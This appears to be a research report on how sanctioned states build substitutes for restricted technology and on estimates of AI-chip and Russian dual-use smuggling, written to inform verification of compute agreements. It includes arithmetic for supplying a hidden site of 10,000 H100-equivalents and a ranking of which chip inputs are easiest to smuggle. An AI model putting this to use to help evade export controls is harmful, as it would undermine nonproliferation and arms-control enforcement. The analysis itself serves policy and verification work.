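The United States and its allies coordinated export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which began work in January 1950, before anyone had made an integrated circuit. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) lists 15 members, including Japan and most of NATO.

Soviet engineers began by copying American chips. In the early 1960s Boris Malin returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with a Texas Instruments SN-51, one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. According to CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025), Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, told his engineers to copy it. Twenty years later they were still copying. The Soviet K1810 processor followed the Intel 8086 by six years, and the K1800 followed a Motorola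 design by seven.

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the overall Soviet lag at four to six years in microprocessors and three to five in memory chips. Its analysts compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent civilian products, so the lag is close to that between first working samples. They thought that allowing for volume and quality would add at least several years. Western and Japanese companies shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

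Low volume also made yields harder to improve. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to long production runs, which quickly revealed what was causing defects. Soviet designers worked around their weak factories by spreading one processor over several simpler chips, each handling a few bits of every number. Western companies rarely did this with the same kind of transistor because it was inefficient.

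A factory in Yerevan shows how little equipment and instructions can achieve without the right skills and materials. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a complete plant from a Japanese company for making plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The company delivered it in December 1976, with enough documents for Soviet engineers to build more plants. The plant was rated at 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, about 4% of its capacity. The CIA's sources blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the equipment. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the year it delivered the plant, so the product would have been outdated even at full output.

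Most of the causes the CIA gave for the lag were domestic. Managers worked to production quotas and had little reason to take risks, institutes kept secrets from each other, and designers produced chips that factories couldn't make. These problems would have slowed Soviet chipmaking without CoCom, so the lag can't be used to measure what the controls achieved. The CIA nevertheless judged that the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only small numbers. Ordinary industry and the Soviet Union's allies had too few.

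### India's supercomputers

In the mid-1980s the United States refused to sell India a supercomputer for weather forecasting, although it later sold India a less powerful Cray. The Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build a machine that could perform more than a billion operations a second at its peak. A prototype ran at a trade show in Zurich in 1990. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the centre delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991, after 300 person-years of work.

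C-DAC was quick because it replaced only part of what it had lost. It connected many ordinary processors made by the British company Inmos and wrote software to divide the work among them. India still couldn't make the processors. If the refusal had covered chips as well as complete machines, the PARAM would have taken far longer, if C-DAC could have built it at all.

C-DAC sold 30 of its supercomputers from 1991 to the mid-1990s, four of them abroad, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. The nuclear and defence laboratories built their own because the United States had barred them from using Crays. Then Cray returned to the Indian market with computers much more advanced than the one India had been refused. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, complained that the Americans now wanted to stop an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. He had an interest in keeping Cray out, but his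 complaint suggests that renewed supply threatened the domestic industry in a way the refusal had not.

Both sides claimed the episode as a success. Gary Milhollin, an American campaigner against nuclear proliferation, said India's need to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the policy of making Crays hard to buy.

### Iran's centrifuge parts

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas in a thin tube, the rotor, to separate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. Longer, faster rotors separate more, but a long tube bends violently at certain speeds. Designers therefore often join short tubes with bellows, thin flexible rings that let the rotor pass through those speeds safely. The bellows are usually made of maraging steel, an extremely strong alloy whose export many governments control.

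Iran's first production centrifuge, the IR-1, copied a Pakistani machine based on Dutch designs stolen in the 1970s. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2021), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges*, describe it as full of problems, even though Iran had obtained the designs. La Radioactivité's *Technical Challenges* quotes an account in which microbes from technicians' hands unbalanced the rotors enough to reduce the machines to powder. Iran still made the IR-1 in large numbers. According to Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, it was running about 6,000 in August 2021 and had thousands more in storage.

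The next Pakistani design needed maraging steel for the rotor too. Iran told international inspectors that it could not make the steel bellows, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges*. It substituted in stages:

1. The experimental IR-2 had a single short rotor of carbon fibre, which needed no bellows but separated less uranium.
2. The IR-2m joined two carbon-fibre rotors with a maraging-steel bellows.
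3. The IR-4 used carbon fibre for the bellows as well.

Specialists generally think a carbon-fibre bellows is harder to make than a steel one, so Iran probably chose carbon fibre because it lacked suitable steel. *Further Indications of Iran's Renewed Interest in Maraging Steel* (Burkhard and Albright, 2021) describes signs that Iran was returning to metal bellows. By then Iran had made no IR-2m centrifuges for years.

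Iran's announcements ran well ahead of its production. It unveiled a new generation of centrifuges in September 2009. A December 2020 law set a target of 1,000 of the later IR-6 machines by late 2021, but *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reported significant delays. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks controls on materials may have limited the IR-2m, whereas Iran got around them more easily for the IR-4 and IR-6. Iran was therefore making its own machines partly from foreign materials. The war of June 2025 destroyed most of its other centrifuge facilities, according to the institute's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, so this record offers little evidence about production since then.

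### Japan's rare earths

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which both countries claim. China then cut off rare-earth exports to Japan. The cutoff was brief, but Japan spent the next 15 years looking for other sources.

Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) reports that China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from 90% to 60%, by about two percentage points a year. Much of the replacement comes from South-East Asia, where the Australian company Lynas refines ore with Japanese backing. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* puts China's share at 80%, but at only a third for finished magnets. The share therefore depends heavily on which products an analyst includes.

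China put pressure on this supply chain again on 6 January 2026, when it tightened controls on seven of the scarcer rare earths and on products containing them. The rule names Japanese military users, but the licensing also slows civilian trade. In the first half of the year, Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat. That was 82% less than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, and the article's opening line wrongly applies the fall to all rare earths, but the figure comes from Japan's Ministry of Finance.

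Trade in magnets fell less. China sent Japan 212 tonnes in August, 17% less than a year earlier, after a fall of 52% in July, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Company filings showed that shortages were beginning to affect the wider Japanese economy, according to Sugiyama and Suzuki's Reuters report, *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (2026).

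Japan mostly looked for other sellers of rare earths rather than trying to make everything itself. This worked best for the more common elements. Japan still has a weakness in a few scarce ones, but it doesn't show in an average across all rare earths.

### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020. Analysts found the first SMIC chips with 7 nm features in 2022. In late 2023, Huawei sold phones with a processor made on an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm process. Volume production therefore began just under three years after the listing.

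That figure makes SMIC look faster than it was, because the work had started earlier. SMIC had hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research executive, in 2017, and one of its customers announced a working test chip on the new process two months before the listing. SMIC already owned immersion lithography machines, and it knew the method worked because TSMC had shown in 2018 that a fab could make 7 nm chips without more advanced lithography.

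SMIC is still well behind the leading chipmakers. Its third-generation process has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* likewise places the process significantly behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Estimates of SMIC's output vary widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put advanced output for the whole country at under 20,000 wafers in February, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years. Capacity can exceed output while a fab installs and adjusts its machines, which may explain part of the difference. The lower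 figure fits better with reports of scarcity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that SMIC's 7 nm capacity limits Chinese AI chips more immediately than design skill does.

Yield figures are older and come from unnamed sources. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that industry sources told CSIS about 20% of SMIC's 7 nm AI dies worked. Morgan Stanley expected a 30% yield by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that four in five of Cambricon's dies fail.

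### How a low yield can still be enough

Yield depends strongly on the size of the die. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the chance that a die escapes them all is:

die yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. The same factory would then produce the following from one wafer, using a standard approximation for the number of dies that fit.

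| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 459 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 | 143 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 | 80 | 18% | 14 |
| Near the largest printable size | 800 | 65 | 12% | 8 |

The 18% for the 910C is close to the 20% that CSIS heard, which gives the model some support, although Epoch AI's 70% is only an assumption. The table also suggests that Huawei made its newer dies smaller to get more chips from each wafer. Each Ascend chip uses two dies, so a wafer yields enough for about 25 of the 950 but only seven of the 910C. Soviet designers split up their processors for much the same reason.

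A state that wanted a hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 20,000 Ascend 950s, since each does about half as much arithmetic as an H100. With 25 working pairs of dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 70%, one wafer gives nearly 18 finished chips, so the state would need about 1,130 wafers. That is less than two days' output for a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month. If only 5% of the dies worked, the state would need about 8,000 wafers, or 12 days' output. At TSMC's price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, the lower yield would raise the cost of the wafers from about $20 million to $140 million. A company would probably cancel the product at that cost, but a government that wanted the chips for military use could pay it.

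Yield losses elsewhere in the chain add up, however. With four HBM stacks per chip, the same 20,000 chips would need about 114,000 stacks to allow for packaging failures. At the earlier estimate of ten working stacks per CXMT wafer, those stacks would take about 11,000 memory wafers, ten times the number of logic wafers. This helps explain why Epoch AI considers memory rather than SMIC the main limit on Huawei.

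Low yield does far more to prevent parity in total computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship. It estimates that the memory for about half a million of those chips came from the stockpile or from smugglers, so the total overstates what China can make alone. About 750,000 more use slower memory without HBM. Epoch AI attributes HBM for only 240,000 chips to CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, and even that number is hard to reconcile with Downing's finding that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume. Still, 240,000 of these chips would supply 12 hidden sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

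### The cases compared

| Case | Supply lost | First working sample | Production in volume | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet microprocessors | Controls from 1950, before chips existed | 4–6 years after the United States | Several years later again, with output 100–1,000 times smaller | Not by 1985, and the gap was growing |
| Indian supercomputers | Mid-1980s | 1990 | 30 sold by the mid-1990s, with foreign processors | No |
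| Iranian advanced centrifuges | Controls tightened over decades | Announced 2009 | Missed its target for late 2021 | No evidence of it |
| Japanese rare earths | September 2010 | Other mines already existed | China's share still 60–80% in early 2026 | Not for dysprosium |
| SMIC's 7 nm chips | December 2020 | 2022 | Late 2023 | No; half TSMC's density in 2026 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | HBM3E samples in October 2026 | Little or none by late 2026 | No |
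| Chinese quartz for crucibles | No ban so far | Pilot production by 2025 | None for the inner layer | No |
| South Korean neon | February 2022 | Shortly before the war | 40% of SK Hynix's supply by October 2022 | Yes, since pure neon is the same everywhere |
| South Korean chip materials | Licensing from July 2019 | Hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020, EUV photoresist in 2021 | About a year for hydrogen fluoride; photoresist still mostly Japanese in 2022 | Unclear for hydrogen fluoride; no for photoresist |

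The fastest cases were South Korean neon and hydrogen fluoride, which local companies already knew how to make in few steps. A proven method also helped SMIC and C-DAC, but it helped Soviet engineers much less, because each American design was years old by the time they finished copying it.

A process with more steps gives a newcomer more ways to fail. A purification plant can refine the same gas twice, but a fab can't repair a die that went wrong in the second month of processing. Stacking dies to make HBM compounds the errors, which is probably one reason CXMT has moved more slowly than SMIC did, although CXMT has had less time since losing its supply.

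Workers in these factories learn much of their skill by practice and can't easily write it down. SMIC gained some of this skill by hiring experienced engineers. Yerevan got machines and documents but not the suppliers and habits of a Japanese factory. Iran's technicians learned that microbes could wreck centrifuges only after losing some.

Military programmes tolerate higher costs than commercial ones do. Albright and colleagues concluded that cost did not seem to constrain Iran, which could accept unreliable centrifuges as long as enough of them ran. Japanese magnet makers, by contrast, compete on price. Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) notes that low mineral prices and high interest rates have left many new mines and refineries outside China short of their targets. Once buyers can get cheap supplies again, they have little commercial reason to keep paying for the alternative.

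State money seems necessary for the hard cases but far from sufficient. India built its first supercomputer with a modest team, while the Soviet Union spent decades of state effort on microelectronics and kept falling behind. In the early years, stockpiled parts can help more than money. Huawei sold AI chips in 2025 with stockpiled TSMC dies and South Korean memory, which gave SMIC and CXMT time to improve. Stockpiles can also make a substitute appear to arrive sooner than it did, because a chip built from foreign parts still carries a Chinese label.

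These cases suggest that a sanctioned state needs about a year to make a simple chemical if it has local producers, and three years or more to develop an advanced chip or memory process. None of them shows a state reaching parity in a complex product within ten years of losing its supply.

### Weaknesses of the evidence

These cases are not a random sample. India and SMIC are well known because they produced something, while many failed projects left no public record, so a list of successes makes substitution look faster than it is. Fujian Jinhua, a memory maker, by contrast prepared to stop work within months of losing its American toolmakers.

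Secrecy can make the dates too early or too late. The CIA relied on Soviet catalogues, published literature and fragmentary reports, so it could have missed military chips that no catalogue listed. It had no firm evidence that any particular Soviet weapon contained a Soviet microprocessor, though it expected to find some. SMIC doesn't publish a roadmap for its most advanced processes, and outsiders learn about each one by buying a phone and examining the chip inside. A teardown can establish that SMIC made a chip, but not how many defective ones it discarded.

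Some sources also have an interest in how quickly sanctioned states appear to have built their own substitutes. C-DAC was describing its own history, and toolmakers and chip designers lobby against controls that cost them sales. Chinese state media benefit from portraying controls as futile, and American officials benefit from portraying them as effective.

The start dates are perhaps the most serious problem, because every lag is measured from them. CoCom's controls came before the first chip, so there is no earlier Soviet record to compare with. SMIC's programme was already under way when the company was listed, and South Korea's neon project began before the war. SMIC's lag would be longer if counted from the start of its programme, and almost zero if counted from the American ban on advanced chipmaking tools in October 2022. Each state also kept some foreign supply, by purchase or by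 smuggling, so the record probably underestimates how long substitution would take after a complete cutoff.

### Did controls speed up Chinese substitution?

Those who think that controls sped up self-reliance point to demand for SMIC's chips. Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its new 5 nm process. It had little reason to buy from SMIC before sanctions forced it to. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly tripled its net profit to $479 million. It could raise prices because many of its customers could not buy elsewhere. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion, and that 90.8% of it came from China.

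Chipmaking knowledge is also spreading within China. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing its 7 nm processes to the foundry group Hua Hong because the government told it to, and that Huawei has shipped several phone chips designed without the latest American software. Chinese AI developers who can't buy enough Nvidia chips have to get Huawei's chips working, and Epoch AI expects their complaints and fixes to improve Huawei's software. The Carnegie Endowment puts much of the blame on Washington for announcing its intentions early and closing loopholes slowly, which gave China the motive and the time to stockpile and build its own industry.

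Huawei's record also supports the case that controls held China back. In 2020 it had access to the best manufacturing process in the world, but in late 2025 it was selling phones with a chip comparable to one that TSMC could have made five years earlier. One of Apple's low-power processor cores now does 20% more work on some tasks than Huawei's fastest core, using less than a quarter of the electricity. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, and thinks that relying on Chinese HBM alone would hold Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Published specifications may understate the gap. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

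The two readings partly describe different companies, since controls took away Huawei's best supplier but gave SMIC a customer it would not otherwise have had. The readings also concern different dates. A protected market can bring forward volume production of a mediocre chip, while the lack of EUV machines and good memory delays parity.

It is hard to tell how much SMIC would have achieved without the listing. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and SMIC's 7 nm work was well advanced before the listing. Hybrid bonding, which joins dies without bumps, offers a rough comparison because most of the machines for it are not under US export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading Dutch maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese companies were still developing their own machines, and the toolmaker Naura unveiled one in March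 2026. China therefore pursues domestic substitutes even for machines it can buy, though fear of a future ban may be one of the reasons. This suggests that lifting controls would not end the effort. But where foreign tools are available, Chinese factories buy them in large numbers, which gives domestic toolmakers fewer orders to learn from.

The Indian and Japanese cases also suggest that access to foreign supply discourages domestic production. Indian supercomputer makers saw Cray's return as a threat, and Japan was still buying most of its rare earths from China 15 years after the cutoff. An agreement that only counted chips, and left the supply of HBM and packaging open, would give a state less reason to build a separate industry than a ban would. If the state built one anyway, the time to ask for inspections would be when it produced a first working sample, since volume production could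 follow within a year or two.

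## How much was smuggled

A state that cannot yet make an input may still be able to buy it from smugglers. Smuggling is hard to measure because smugglers hide it. Researchers estimate it from customs data, court papers and black-market advertisements. The best customs data cover Russia since 2022, while the evidence on AI chips comes mostly from prosecutors and reporters.

### Russia after February 2022

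After Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition led by the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan restricted exports of 50 kinds of goods that Russian arms makers need. This "common high priority" (CHP) list includes processors, bearings and machine tools. Russia has stopped publishing detailed trade figures, so researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) add up what other countries report selling to it.

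Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in the first-quarter *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that Russia's imports of these goods fell almost at once to well under half their earlier average, then recovered somewhat by late 2022 through Chinese sales. In the second-quarter edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) report that total imports never regained their pre-war level, although Russia needed more of these goods than before. China's share of the imports rose from 25–30% to 75–85%.

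Much of this trade is not leakage, because the coalition's rules never covered the sellers. Shkurenko (2026), in *Sanctions Circumvention*, attributes about 67% of Russia's imports of listed goods to producers outside the coalition. Another 16% came from coalition countries through intermediaries elsewhere, and 13% came from coalition companies' factories abroad, which makes 29% in all. Before the war coalition countries supplied more than half of the listed goods, and total imports have since fallen by more than half for long periods. Using a half for both gives:

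leakage ≈ (0.5 × 0.29) ÷ 0.5 = 29%

Both roundings make this figure too high. Higher prices do too, since the trade data record money and not quantity.

Older records suggest far more leakage. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an earlier KSE study found that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below their pre-sanctions level. It used records of individual Russian transactions, which were more complete than other countries' reports but have since become patchy. Re: Russia (2024) traced about 39% of the military goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 to the United States, Taiwan and the EU. The same formula gives (0.9 × 0.39) ÷ 0.5, or about 70%.

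Part of the fall from 70% to 29% is probably real, since Shkurenko also finds that Russia relied more on coalition companies in 2023 than it does now. But Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that their data systematically undercount smuggling, and they suspect that China and Hong Kong underreport. So even in the best-documented case, the estimate varies by more than a factor of two depending on which records are used.

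Pressure on intermediaries can work quickly. India's monthly sales to Russia of one group of listed goods, which includes electronic components and cameras, rose from between $1 million and $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about such transactions in a July letter. By September, sales had fallen to $7 million.

Russia also pays more for the goods it gets. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (Moscow Times, 2025) reports a Bank of Finland study which found that the price of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* (Ukrinform) reports that Russia spent 76% more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13% fewer, so the price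 per bearing doubled. Atradius, a credit insurer, cites research showing that Russian prices for chips from two American makers rose 2.2 and 2.6 times in two years.

Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate an even higher Chinese premium, with Russia paying about four times what China's other customers paid by 2025. Russia's average premium over world prices, across all suppliers, stayed below 50% for most of the war. They warn that such results depend heavily on how researchers treat extreme prices. Russia was also already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods.

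### Estimates for AI chips in China

The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, then predicted that Chinese buyers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year by smuggling if they made an effort (CNAS, 2023). Its follow-up, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), estimated that about 140,000 smuggled chips had reached China in 2024 alone, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

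Grunewald and Fist multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both figures come from news reports, so they used wide ranges. They also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

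Some of these listings are probably fake, and two brokers may advertise the same stock. But the largest buyers deal directly with suppliers, so their purchases would not appear on these sites.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first covers chips leaving the legal supply chain. It adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, discounts claims that may be wrong, and scales up the result to allow for undiscovered cases, giving about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second covers chips on sale in China and extends the vendor method, giving about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but they are not fully independent because several cases appear in both.

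| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The figure given here for Grunewald and Fist is lower than their 140,000 because many of the chips were older and weaker than the H100. Epoch AI's median equals about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's. It leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, since renting them is generally legal.

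Smuggled chips were surprisingly cheap. Grunewald and Fist describe an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each with their servers, and found that prices in China were not much higher than in the United States. Delivery took weeks. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges. But HBM on the Chinese black market now costs about 20 times what Chinese companies paid for it legally in late 2024. Chinese buyers could apparently get whole chips more easily in 2024 and 2025 than they can get separate HBM now.

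### The prosecutions

Court cases give firmer quantities, although most of the charges are unproven. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, published in December 2025, describes the case of Hao Global, a Houston company whose owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from the case as having reached China, but $160 million would buy more than 5,000 at about $30,000 each. The quantity in an indictment can therefore be much larger than the quantity delivered.

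The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors say at least $510 million of these servers went to China in a few weeks in spring 2025. When auditors came that August, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s.

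On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a defendant to the case, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), which also alleges that some of the servers were for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed and its customers. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports that one of the original defendants pleaded guilty in October, another has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and a third man are fugitives. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", or Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful.

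The new charges may lower the estimates of total smuggling. Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed as a separate case because the company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. If some of them were in the Super Micro servers, Epoch AI has counted them twice, and its total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents for all known cases is too high by up to 111,000. The overlap may be small, since Megaspeed reportedly had other suppliers and Super Micro says it stopped dealing with the company in February 2025.

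### Counting only those caught

Known cases are a sample of the smuggling that went wrong. To estimate the rest, a researcher has to guess how much smuggling comes to light:

total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of smuggling came to light, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its estimate of 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents therefore implies that about 130,000 from known cases reached China. The total would be 1.3 million if only 10% of smuggling came to light, and about 165,000 if 80% did. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and says the evidence cannot determine the true one.

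There is reason to suspect a low detection rate. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australasia, and spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. They estimate that smugglers made more than that in profit from three cases.

The known total also depends on very few discoveries. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would be about a tenth as large if investigators had missed them. Finding another operation on the same scale would change the total just as much.

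Recent years appear to have had less smuggling than they did because prosecutions come after the smuggling begins. Hao Global's owner pleaded guilty a year after his scheme began, and the Super Micro charges came about two years after the first purchases. An estimate made today can therefore draw on hardly any cases from 2026. Averaging these delays would also understate how long smuggling lasts, because the average leaves out smugglers who haven't been caught.

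### State programmes of the Cold War and after

Governments that organised their own smuggling often kept it hidden for much longer. From the 1970s, a KGB department was responsible for obtaining Western technology listed by Soviet arms ministries. The programme had run for roughly a decade by 1981, when one of the department's officers, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing its documents to French intelligence, about 4,000 in all. Western governments learned the programme's full extent from these documents.

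The best-known single sale began the same year, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines with controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms maker. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers. CoCom barred such sales, so the sellers passed the machines off as simpler models. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in December 1985, more than four years after the contract. Japan's first inquiry found nothing, and the affair became public only in 1987. Analysts still disagree about how much the machines helped, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

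A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran from 1987 and later to North Korea and Libya. Workshops and trading companies in several countries supplied the network. American and British intelligence had informants inside it by about 2000, but it kept operating until October 2003, when officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya had ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges.

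Informants exposed all of these operations. Trade records contributed little, perhaps because the buyers wanted a few particular items rather than a steady flow of goods.

### What makes a good easy to smuggle

HBM stacks are easier to smuggle than finished chips in servers because they are worth far more per kilogram. A stack weighs about 0.2 grams. A kilogram of stacks was worth about $1 million at the 2024 price and would be worth $20 million at the current black-market price, compared with about $3,000 for a kilogram of eight-chip servers. The 50,000 stacks in 10,000 H100s weigh about 10 kilograms. Servers containing the same number of H100s would weigh more than 160 tonnes, at about 130 kilograms each.

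Process gases are worth much less per kilogram. Even tungsten hexafluoride costs only about $250 a kilogram, and it travels in heavy steel cylinders. But value per kilogram cannot explain why smugglers rarely move lithography machines. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and costs about $200 million, or roughly $1,100 a kilogram, several times the price of the gas.

The number of resellers also affects how easily a product can be traced. ASML sells its machines directly to a small number of fabs and knows where each one went. Nvidia's chips usually pass through a server maker and sometimes through several distributors and resellers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that the chips probably leaked from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). HBM makers have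 few customers, so a diverted stack should be easier to trace, but the trade in memory attached to cheap processors shows that diversion can still happen.

Large machines also need the maker's engineers to service them, whereas a running chip needs no help from Nvidia. But servicing is a barrier only while the maker respects the ban. Toshiba Machine's own staff, for example, helped install the machines it had sold illegally.

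Machine tools are the only group of listed goods that Russia now imports more of than before the war, but most of the increase came from Chinese producers, so Russia was mainly buying substitutes. It paid about four times as much for them as China's other customers did. Shkurenko counts about 1,500 foreign machines in Russian arms production, more than a tenth of them from the Japanese company DMG Mori, but that total does not separate smuggled machines from those Russia bought legally before 2022.

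In the following ranking, the values per kilogram are rough, and the one for photoresist is an assumption.

| Input | Value per kilogram | Resellers | Need for the maker after sale | Ease of smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | $3,000 in servers, over $20,000 as separate cards | Many | Little | Very high |
| HBM stacks | $1 million to $20 million | Few | None | High |
| Logic dies | About $300,000 | Few | None | High, as Huawei's TSMC dies showed |
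| Machine parts | Varies widely | Many, mostly unofficial | Some | Moderate |
| Advanced photoresist | About $1,000 | Few | Fresh supplies every few months | Moderate |
| Quartz crucibles | Tens of dollars | Few | None | Moderate, since AI chips need so few |
| Process gases | Up to about $250 | Several | Regular deliveries | Low |
| Large machines | About $1,000 | Almost none | High | Low |

Finished chips rank above HBM because a smuggled chip is ready to use, while an HBM stack still needs a logic die and a packaging plant willing to handle it. This holds even though a stack is worth far more for its weight. Prices in China support the ranking, since the markup has been much smaller on finished chips than on HBM.

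### What a leak means for a verifier

A leak of 10% makes a stockpile last only about 11% longer, so it does little to weaken denial unless the state gives all the smuggled goods to a single laboratory. For this reason, CNAS argued in 2023 that smuggling should ideally stay well below the needs of one AI lab, at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025.

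Counting is far less forgiving, because what matters is the number of hidden chips and not their share of the total. If an agreement can tolerate H hidden chips a year and the monitored factories make P, then:

highest acceptable leakage = H ÷ P

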